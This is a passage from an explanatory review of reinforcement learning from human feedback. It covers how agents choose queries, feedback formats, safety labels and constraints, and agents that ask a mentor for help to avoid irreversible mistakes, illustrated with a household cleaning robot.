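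Some of the labels are wrong, because an agent acting at random occasionally does something useful. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small. When they added their method to four existing algorithms on nine simulated tasks, it significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made learning significantly worse. In three further tests, poor data from a related task worked about as well as poor data from the task itself.

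They also ran a study with 16 people, most of whom had some background in AI. Seven taught an agent to swing up a pendulum, with a budget of 40 comparisons, and twelve taught one to swing up a pole on a cart, with a budget of 48. Each person taught one agent that used the new method and one that used PEBBLE alone. On both tasks the new method was significantly better, either in final performance or over the whole of training. A session took 1 to 1.5 hours, although it involved at most about a hundred comparisons.

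Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with anyone other than the authors.

### Asking where the models disagree

Calculating the value of information of every possible comparison is impractical for large models, so many methods use disagreement among an ensemble of models as a substitute that takes less computation. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of people's answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs whose predictions varied most.

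Suppose the three models predict that the first clip of a pair has a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred. The average is 0.5 and the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.107. At least one model must be badly wrong, so a person's answer will be useful. If all three models predict 0.5 for another pair, the variance is 0. Those clips may be equally good, such as two tidy ways of mopping the same floor, and a person's choice between them would be nearly random.

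PEBBLE usually chose pairs with average predictions near 50–50, a rule that can't tell these two pairs apart. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses a filter that can. It calculates the entropy of each model's prediction, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 for a 50–50 one, and averages the results. The pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an average entropy of 0.45. The pair with three predictions of 0.5 has an average of 0.69, which is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the filter removes it. Turning the filter off made performance only slightly worse.

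Agreement at 0.5 can also mean that none of the models was trained on anything like the pair. If no one has judged a clip of the robot near the stairs, three similar models may all give the same prediction with no data to support it. An ensemble is useful only if its members keep making different predictions wherever they lack data. Singhal and colleagues encourage this by starting each member from different random weights and penalising it for moving far from those weights.

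The evidence for choosing queries by disagreement is mixed. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got worse results with it than with random queries, and Ye and Benton's rules for picking difficult cases did no better than chance. The best evidence for it comes from AERO, which uses disagreement to decide whether a language model's prompt needs a judge. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of the ensemble votes for one. The judge compares two of the responses if the votes are split, and the ensemble supplies the label if its members mostly agree. The ensemble's labels train only the language model, because training the ensemble on them would reinforce its mistakes.

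With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, AERO used 31,500 judgements, compared with 45,300 for the most similar earlier method and 64,000 for ordinary online training. It won 15.3% of comparisons in an outside test that corrects for length, against 14.2% and 12.9% for the others. With a 1-billion-parameter model, AERO again needed the fewest judgements, but its score was too close to those of two other methods to tell which was best.

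Singhal and colleagues also tried sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random. On average over three runs, random selection did worse at every budget, so the advantage came from choosing the right prompts and not just from asking about fewer. Their judge was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who answer inconsistently.

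### Ten times fewer labels for a language model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the idea to a language model with nine billion parameters. Their system works through prompts in batches of 64:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward predictors, called heads, estimates the probability that each response would beat each of the others. The heads are small networks on top of one large shared network, so together they add less than 5% to its size.
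3. For each prompt, the system finds the pair on which the 100 estimates have the greatest variance and sends it to the judge.
4. The judge's choices update the main reward model and then each of the heads.
5. The reward model trains the language model on the judged pairs and on others that the judge never saw, such as the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.

Each head also contains a random network that never changes, which helps the heads to keep disagreeing about unfamiliar responses.

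One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so the judge's choice indicates which one is better.

Training in step 5 uses a signal for each response, P − ½ + ε, where P is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. Without ε, the two signals in a pair add up to zero. For example, if P is 0.8 for the better response, it gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. Online training with signals like these improved the model for a while, but then its performance collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by making ε a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. If ε were 0.05, the signals would be +0.35 and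 −0.25, so training would encourage good responses more strongly than it discouraged bad ones. The evidence that this works is experimental, not derived from theory. Slower learning, or going back to a version from before the collapse, gave worse results.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched offline training on 200,000. In offline training, all the responses come from the original model, so the model being trained never gets feedback on its later attempts. The tenfold reduction therefore reflects the benefits of both fresh responses and well-chosen pairs. A version that used fresh responses but picked pairs at random also did much better than offline training, though not as well as the full method.

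Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices could match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold reduction. They extrapolated from the curve w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where w is the win rate against the original model after n choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately to each method. The training set had only 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve extends about 5,000 times beyond the data.

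The projection is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. If both curves have this shape, the number of offline choices needed to match the new method grows as a power of the number the new method uses. That power must be about 2.2 for the saving to grow from the measured tenfold to the projected 1,000-fold. If it were 1.5, the saving at a million choices would be about 70-fold.

These choices were also simulated, by a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. The model chose using the Bradley-Terry formula, which is exactly how the system assumed its judge would choose.

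### When optimism asks the wrong question

Picking the most uncertain pair can waste questions on comparing bad responses. Many theoretical algorithms instead use a form of optimism. They favour a reward function that fits the answers so far and gives the best possible policy the largest advantage over a baseline policy. A penalty of strength β also discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that this kind of exploration can be extremely slow.

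Their example has three possible responses. A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and the baseline policy usually gives A. The agent starts by picking responses at random, so there is a 4/9 chance that A doesn't appear in the first pair, in which case the judge's answer contains no information about A. The optimistic algorithm favours reward estimates that make its new policy look much better than the baseline, so it rates A as worthless and B or C as excellent. Its new policy gives A with a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Both responses in the next pair come from this policy, so the judge almost certainly compares B and C again.

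With a probability of at least 16%, the agent remains stuck for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, and its policy is at least ½ worse than the best one throughout. That is about 11,000 rounds if r_max/β is 10, and about 240 million if it is 20. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, used a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, which would make r_max/β at least 50 even if r_max were 1.

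The algorithm's estimate of how B compares with A is uncertain, but it keeps collecting comparisons between B and C. One possible correction is to take one response from the current policy and the other from the fixed reference model, but this fails if the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model's usual response has a reward of 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Both rare responses would beat the usual one more than 99.9% of the time, so these comparisons barely distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan proved that comparing against the reference model can also leave the algorithm stuck for a very long time.

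Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, had already pointed out that an agent learns little from weak opponents. Their algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with the latest improved policy. It was the first algorithm proven to need a number of comparisons that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the range of rewards.

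Li and Yan's own remedy updates the opponent in every round. The judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the current policy also becomes the baseline for the next optimistic step. The opponent improves along with the agent, and the questions concern differences the agent is unsure about. After T rounds, the regret is at most about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by factors that grow only polynomially. The exponent of T is 1/2 when β is 0 and 2/3 when β is 1. Li and Yan suspect that any method that removes the exponential delay must learn more slowly when β is larger. Their proof covers only a bandit, with a fixed set of responses and no prompts.

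Optimism may not be necessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that follows its best current estimate and compares its responses with those of the reference model, and proved that its regret grows only as log(T). The penalty makes the agent explore, because it prevents the probability of any response from falling below exp(−η) times its probability in the reference model, where η is 1/β. However, the bound also contains the factor exp(η), which is 2.7 when β is 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ when β is 0.02. The guarantee is therefore useful for a policy that stays close to a good starting point, but much less useful for a robot that has to learn something quite new.

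Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, returned to optimism but based it on what past comparisons have covered. They describe each response by a list of numbers taken from inside the language model, and ψ is the difference between a pair's two lists. The exploration bonus for a pair is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where the matrix V accumulates the differences from all past comparisons. With one number per response, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(n + 1) after n similar comparisons, so it halves after 3 and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 99.

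This works like counting visits, but it doesn't require the same response to appear twice, so it could also suit a robot with a camera. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers describing a response, and it introduces a measure of how widely the comparisons cover the possible differences. A language model can get wide coverage by writing strange responses, but a robot has to make strange movements to get it.

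### From sentences to movements

A language model can generate 16 responses and a judge need only see two. A bad response does no harm until someone acts on it. But a robot has to perform a movement before anyone can watch the recording. Producing 16 candidates therefore takes 16 real attempts, and a fair comparison requires returning the robot to the same starting position each time. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could reset their agents to any state, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different states.

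Using disagreement to choose which recordings to show people is much safer than using it to choose what the robot does next. A robot that sought out disagreement would go where its predictions are least reliable, whereas choosing among existing recordings requires no new trials. In a small test in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people used recorded behaviour to teach an agent to reach a goal in a simulated maze. Selecting queries by disagreement worked best, scoring 122.6, compared with 134.6 for an agent given the true reward. The test didn't show any saving in human time, because each person had already answered 100 random queries and the method chose from those. Old recordings also don't show what happens in places the robot has never been.

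Consequences can also appear after a clip ends. A judge can read a whole written response, but a two-second clip of a wet mop moving towards an electrical outlet may stop before the short circuit. Asghari and colleagues leave such delayed consequences and the extension of their method to agents for future work.

Giving feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions saves people a lot of work when the agent is in a simulator. With a robot in an office, the same approach would leave more than 99% of its behaviour unreviewed, and people would judge the rest only after it had happened.

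## What kind of answer should people give, and can it mark danger?

A comparison shows which of two clips a person prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. If the cleaning robot breaks a vase in one clip and drives off the top stair in the other, the owner will choose the vase, and a robot that learns only from such choices may go on breaking vases. More comparisons don't solve this unless one of the clips shows a known borderline case. The reason for a choice can also be unclear, since the owner may have picked a clip because it was safer or because it was faster. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats people's preferences as an unknown mixture of aims.

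### Five kinds of answer

| Answer | What the owner does | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Gives a clip of mopping 6 out of 10 | How good the clip is, on a scale that people may use inconsistently |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | Which clip is better, but not whether either is acceptable |
| Yes-or-no safety label | Marks driving forward here as unsafe | That this action is unacceptable, but not how bad it is or what to do instead |
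| Correction | Steers the robot around a vase | That the owner's action was better than the robot's |
| Demonstration | Guides the robot through the task | That the owner's route was better than the alternatives, if the owner did it well |

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make several of these formats comparable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each answer then rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose the features are square metres cleaned and number of collisions, and the owner prefers a clip with 5 square metres cleaned and no collisions to one with 7 square metres cleaned and one collision. The penalty for a collision must then be at least as large as the reward for cleaning 2 square metres.

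A comparison, a correction or an emergency stop gives one such limit. A demonstration gives many, because at every step the owner chose one action over all the others. With five queries of each kind in a small test environment, demonstrations left the narrowest range of possible weights. With unlimited answers, comparisons did best, since they can rank any two pieces of behaviour, including two bad ones. Both results are for feedback without mistakes. Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain. For example, no demonstration in a single-storey office shows how bad it is to fall down the stairs.

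This suggests starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found that this order worked best in eight small grid worlds. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proved that collecting demonstrations before actively chosen comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

The format of answers seems to matter less when they are plentiful. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback of each type in ten environments. Several types gave competitive results, and none was best in every environment. Because the feedback was simulated, the comparison leaves out human effort.

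Less informative formats often take less effort to give. Coroiu and colleagues note that yes-or-no ratings are quick and easy to give, but an agent needs more of them. Guiding a robot by hand is physical work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared the workload ratings of 12 people who answered comparison queries with those of 12 others who had corrected a robot by moving it. The queries removed the physical effort, and the study found no evidence that they took more mental effort, although with groups this small it could easily have missed a modest difference.

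*Beyond Labels* combines the two considerations by picking the query with the most expected information per second of human time. In its word-labelling task, the relative value of the query types barely changed during learning. But for a robot learning a reward, the best query type does change, so the robot has to keep reconsidering which to use.

### Choosing the situation and the format

In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026), a robot chooses both the situations it asks about and the form of the answer. The robot already knows its task, but not which of its actions have side effects, such as knocking over a vase. A classifier learns from people's answers to predict whether each action's side effects are absent, mild or severe, and the robot's planner deducts 0, 5 or 10 points accordingly.

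Every format introduces errors. If the owner merely disapproves of an action, the robot treats the action as a severe mistake, because disapproval doesn't show how bad it was. If the owner corrects an action, the robot treats every action except the owner's as unacceptable in that state. If the owner picks the safer of two actions, the robot marks the other as unacceptable even if both were safe. Using several formats can keep any one of these errors from dominating.

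In each round, the robot groups similar states into clusters and samples some from every cluster. It takes more from clusters where its predictions were furthest from the latest answers, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(l) log( p(l) / q(l) )

The sum runs over the three categories l. For a given state, p(l) is the share of actions that the feedback places in category l, and q(l) is the share that the classifier predicted. Suppose the classifier predicted that three of a state's four actions were harmless and one was severe, but the feedback places two in each of those two categories. Then D = 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.14. D is 0 whenever the shares match, even if the classifier picked the wrong actions as dangerous.

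The robot then chooses the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √( log t / n(f) )

where ψ(f) is the chance that the person will answer in that format, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the number of the round, and n(f) is how often the robot has received such answers. Anand and colleagues call V(f) the information gain, but the robot calculates it after training on the answers, so it is really the mismatch that remains. A small V(f) means that the classifier learned well from that format. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely tried.

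For example, suppose a request for approval has a 90% chance of an answer, a cost of 1 and a remaining mismatch of 0.2, so its first term is 4.5. A request for a demonstration has a 60% chance, a cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.05, so its first term is 4.0. At round 20, after 15 approvals and 2 demonstrations, the second terms are 0.45 for approval and 1.22 for demonstration. The totals are 4.9 and 5.2, so the robot asks for a demonstration. It stops asking when its budget runs out or when the predictions match the feedback closely enough.

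In three simulated tasks, with a program giving the answers, the method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, but it took longer routes. In a simulated city where crossing grass did damage, its average journey scored 64.8, where lower is better, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one given full information about them in advance.

Anand and colleagues also tested the method with 30 people and a real robot arm, which had to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects on a table. Each person taught the arm in four ways during a session of about an hour. The average penalty for side effects was 3.83 with the full method, 10.50 when the robot asked only for demonstrations, and 11.55 when it chose the situations at random. An earlier method, which chooses formats by how reliably the person uses them, averaged 5.00.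 That is about one standard error worse than the full method, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for reduced effort is weaker. On a seven-point workload scale, people rated approvals at 2.1 and demonstrations at 2.6, which was the only significant difference between formats. The full method scored 2.3, which wasn't significantly lower than any other method's score. The approach assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and it works only where the designers can divide the world into discrete states.

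### Labelling an action before the robot takes it

In the robot-arm study, people approved or rejected actions shown in a simulation, so bad actions did no damage. A robot without a simulator can get a similar benefit by asking people about actions it hasn't taken.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) builds a method called SABRE on this idea. Its example is a robot that learns to vacuum a house without falling down the stairs, running over electrical cords or sucking up the owner's belongings. The owner labels actions as safe or unsafe between episodes, so nobody has to respond while the robot is moving. The robot can ask about any action, including ones it avoided, but only in states it has already observed.

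SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. Suppose each candidate sets a minimum distance from the stairs for driving forward. If the owner labels driving forward as safe at 1 metre and unsafe at 20 centimetres, every candidate with a minimum between those distances remains, so the robot can't yet tell which distances in between are safe. Numerical safety scores would narrow this gap faster, because the robot could use the trend in the scores to estimate where driving forward becomes unsafe.

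The robot takes only actions that all the remaining candidates classify as safe. SABRE rewards it for reaching states where the candidates disagree about at least one action. The robot reaches these states without taking the disputed actions, so it avoids the danger that seeking disagreement would pose for an ordinary agent. The owner then labels those actions. If driving forward at 90 centimetres is labelled safe, the robot can go a little further next time and ask about 80. SABRE repeats this once for every step in an episode, because each repetition settles the safety of one more step along any safe route. The robot learns to vacuum efficiently only after these repetitions are finished.

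If the assumptions hold, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action during or after training, and with high probability its final policy is close to the best safe one. Apart from smaller factors, the number of labels grows with H² log(1/ε), where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 100 times as many episodes but only about 3 times as many labels.

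The assumptions are demanding. All labels must be correct, and the robot must start with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. The true safety rule must also be among the candidates. If every candidate depends only on the distance to the stairs but the real danger is a wet floor, an unsafe action can count as safe under all of them.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with five-step episodes, where the robot could learn the safety rule quickly on a route with little reward or slowly on one with more. SABRE spent 5,500 of its 7,000 episodes exploring safety. It took no unsafe actions, reached nearly the best possible reward, and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm without safety labels took many unsafe actions. A simpler method, which pursued reward and requested labels for any uncertain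 actions it encountered, also performed very well, but it learned the rule more slowly and has no comparable guarantee on the number of labels.

### Labelling whole stretches of behaviour

Judging actions one at a time is slow, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses labels on longer stretches of behavior. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator views a whole episode and then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.

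The algorithm must then work out which state was to blame. The obvious approach is to multiply the estimated probabilities that each state is safe, but over a long segment this product collapses. Even if each of 500 states had a 99% chance of being safe, the product would be 0.7%, and in practice training became unstable. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the results. With enough data, the classifier's estimate that a state is safe approaches

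g / (g + b)

where g is how often the state appears in safe segments and b is how often it appears in unsafe ones. The algorithm treats the state as unsafe if the result is below one half.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its safety estimate is 0. The errors affect only safe states. For example, a harmless stretch of corridor that leads to the stairs might appear in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. Its estimate would be 0.38, and the robot would learn to avoid it. Chirra and colleagues proved that the estimates err only on the side of caution if the feedback covers every state. Shorter segments reduce the errors but require more labels.

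To decide which episodes to show, RLSF converts each state into a short code that similar states share, and counts the codes it has shown before. Sharing codes makes counting possible even when no state occurs exactly twice. RLSF requests labels if an episode contains enough states with new codes, so queries become rarer as the agent's behaviour settles down. In a comparison with about 2,000 queries per method, choosing episodes by novelty worked better than choosing them at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

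On 11 simulated benchmark tasks, RLSF clearly outperformed two other methods that learn from safety feedback, even though they received labels for every episode. In seven tasks, it came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true safety costs. Safety costs learned with a simple point-shaped robot were also good enough to train a four-legged one on the same task without further feedback.

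The amount of feedback varied widely between tasks. In one swimming task, RLSF needed about 650 labels, each on a whole episode. In tasks with small obstacles, a label on a longer segment didn't show which state was at fault, so Chirra and colleagues used a separate label for every step. One of these tasks involved about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which would take a person about 2,200 hours to label at one second per step. A script with access to the true costs supplied all the feedback, so the study doesn't show how well RLSF works when people make mistakes.

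RLSF doesn't guarantee safety during training, because the agent acts before the evaluator labels its behaviour. It also has to be given a limit on how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) removes the need for that limit. Its method, TraCeS, isn't given the safety costs, the acceptable total or even the number of safety rules. It estimates how each step changes the probability that a stretch of behaviour is safe, using one yes-or-no label for the whole stretch. A step that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.38 multiplies it by 0.4, so the method assigns that step most of the blame.

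Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, again with labels from a script. In all 12, the final policies averaged fewer unsafe steps than the hidden limit of 25. In the eight tasks with published label counts, TraCeS used between 2,700 and 5,800 labelled stretches, fewer than RLSF in six of the eight. Both methods had first trained on an existing labelled dataset. TraCeS doesn't guarantee safety during training either, and its target was 90% safe episodes. A limit of 25 unsafe steps may suit a robot that sometimes moves too fast, but it is unsuitable when each unsafe step is a fall down the stairs.

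People can also convey a safety rule by demonstrating the task safely, without labelling anything unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses such demonstrations when the task reward is known but the safety rule isn't. The agent has to weigh an action's reward against the risk that it is unsafe. An action missing from the demonstrations may be dangerous, or the demonstrator may have had no reason to take it.

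### Staying within limits throughout training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combined comparisons with yes-or-no safety judgements and proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during training stays within its safety limits. Their method makes small random changes to the current policy and uses people's comparisons of the resulting behaviour to work out how to improve the policy. It uses separate yes-or-no judgements to measure how far the current policy is from breaking a limit.

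The method maximises

reward + η × log(margin)

with one logarithm for each safety limit. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, so the policy meets increasing resistance near the limit. The strength of this resistance is η divided by the margin. If η is 0.1, it is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. Because people's answers are noisy, the method uses a cautious estimate of the margin and restricts each update so that it can use up at most half of what is left.

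This guarantee requires a starting policy that already satisfies every limit with some margin. It also requires an extremely large number of human judgements. The number of queries grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the target error, so halving the target error multiplies the queries by about 256. Another term in the query count grows with the fifth power of the number of policy parameters.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with three billion parameters, but trained only eight additional parameters. Simulated judges gave about 157 million answers over 300 updates. At three seconds per answer, people would have needed about 131,000 hours to give that many. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no policy it ran during training broke the safety limit. A competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its successive policies broke the limit.

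The limits apply to a policy's average behaviour, so a policy can satisfy them and still produce an occasional harmful answer. SABRE's guarantee covers every action, which a robot near a staircase needs, but the robot must already have a safe policy to fall back on.

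## Can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

SABRE also relies on someone returning the robot to its starting point after every episode, which may not be possible if the robot has fallen down the stairs. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that operate continuously without resets. These agents can ask for help from a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that shows what it would do in the current situation.

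### Why a small average loss isn't enough

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever. In an otherwise identical environment, the actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so no algorithm does well in both.

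Most learning theory assumes that such traps don't exist. Some proofs require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and others that it starts over after each episode. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can try everything and make up for its mistakes later. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to do this, which usually include some random exploration, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

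Under an ordinary guarantee, the average loss per step approaches zero as the job gets longer, but the total loss may still grow without limit. That is acceptable for streaks on a floor but not for catastrophes, because the chance of surviving a job is the product of the chances of surviving each step. If the cleaning robot runs a 0.1% risk of disaster at every step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

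Suppose the robot is more careful on longer jobs, so that its risk per step is 1/√T on a job of T steps. Its average loss approaches zero as T grows, which would satisfy an ordinary guarantee. At T = 10,000, however, the risk is 1% per step and the chance of survival is about e^(−100). Even a risk of 1/T per step leaves only a 37% chance of survival on a long job. The risk per step must shrink faster than 1/T for the total risk to approach zero. At 1/T^1.5, for example, the robot would have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

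### Multiplying the chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this product. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action for that situation and takes it. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids a catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs for all T steps gives the chance of getting through the whole job, and the regret compares two such products:

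R = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of finishing safely and the agent has a 96% chance, this multiplicative regret is 0.03. The mentor need not be perfect, since the agent only has to become almost as safe as the mentor. As the number of steps T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps with a query must approach zero. The total regret can shrink on a longer job because the agent knows T in advance and can set a stricter standard of caution. Unlike active reinforcement learning, this model does not penalize queries.

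The agent never observes the payoffs. A robot that passes the top of the stairs safely sees that it didn't fall, but not whether its chance of falling was one in ten or one in a million. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers, and needs a way to apply them to situations it hasn't asked about.

Plaut and colleagues assume that it can transfer an answer to a similar situation at a limited cost. They call this local generalisation:

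|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is what the mentor would do in the current situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and another situation x′. The left side is how much the robot's chance of avoiding disaster in x changes if it takes the mentor's action for x′ instead of the one for x. Suppose the owner steers left 50 centimetres from the stairs, and the robot copies this at 48 centimetres without asking. If L is 0.5 per metre, copying changes its chance of avoiding disaster by at most 0.5 × 0.02, or one percentage point.

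### When rare questions fail

Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose share of queries approaches zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof uses situations spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with two possible actions. The line is divided into equal sections, and a separate coin flip for each section determines which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. Because the coin flips are separate, an answer in one section gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

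In the proof, the number of sections, f, is much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than the number of steps. The agent therefore never asks for help in most sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most L/(2f), which is small but adds up because the agent visits each section many times. If there were as many sections as steps, the risk from mistakes would be too small for the proof to work. In that case, with L = 1, even an agent that was always wrong would have more than a 60% chance of surviving a long job.

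For example, suppose L = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 32,000 sections, it gets answers in at most about 3% of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of about 8 in a million, and the agent takes one on nearly half a million steps, so it has about a 2% chance of surviving. If it asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps, and there are a million sections, its chance of surviving is about 4 in a million. Knowing L and the whole sequence of situations in advance wouldn't help, because neither shows which action is safe in a section.

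### When asking works

The mentor in that proof follows a rule with no pattern for the agent to learn. The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations where every possible combination of actions matches some policy in the family. Suppose every policy in the family has the form "turn away if the stairs are closer than some distance". At any one distance, some policies turn away and others drive on. But no policy drives on at 30 centimetres and turns away at 60, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

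A finite VC dimension is enough if an adversary can choose the probabilities of different situations at each step but can't make them too concentrated. If the adversary can choose exact situations, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The simple rule about the stairs doesn't meet this requirement, because the adversary can keep picking distances inside whatever gap remains.

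Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts. The first is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor at randomly chosen steps and uses the answers to update the weights. At other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.

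The second part decides whether the agent may take the proposed action. The agent looks for the nearest situation in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks for help again. Suppose the robot is 30 centimetres from the stairs and the proposed action is to drive forward, but the closest the owner has demonstrated driving forward is 62 centimetres from the stairs. The robot should ask, even if the owner demonstrated turning away at 31 centimetres, because that demonstration isn't evidence that driving forward is safe.

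Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps and one number from 0 to 1 describes each situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem allows about 100 mistakes and sets the distance limit at 0.0001. With L = 1, the mistakes add at most 100 × 0.0001, or 1%, to the risk of catastrophe. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions at random and up to 10,000 more about unfamiliar situations. It still asks on about one step in ten, but that share falls as the run gets longer.

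The distance rule works only because of local generalisation. Without it, a single mistake might be fatal however close the earlier situation was. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe without local generalisation, even if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are well spread out.

### When actions change the future

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, and the only goal is to avoid disaster. A real robot's actions determine where it ends up, and it must also complete tasks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the theory to a Markov decision process with infinitely many possible states, no resets, and actions the agent can't undo.

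Whether regret reflects an irreversible mistake depends on how it is defined. Suppose one action leads to "Heaven", where every later step earns 1, and another leads to "Hell", where every later step earns 0. Some earlier theory compares the agent with the best policy on the states the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly well, because no action there is better than any other. In the sequel, Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor separately from the same state and compare their total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of T − 1.

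The proof proceeds in three steps:

1. It starts with a standard algorithm that sees the correct action after every step, and converts it into one that learns only from occasional queries.
2. It adds the rule of asking about unfamiliar situations, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. It shows that this algorithm, without any changes, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

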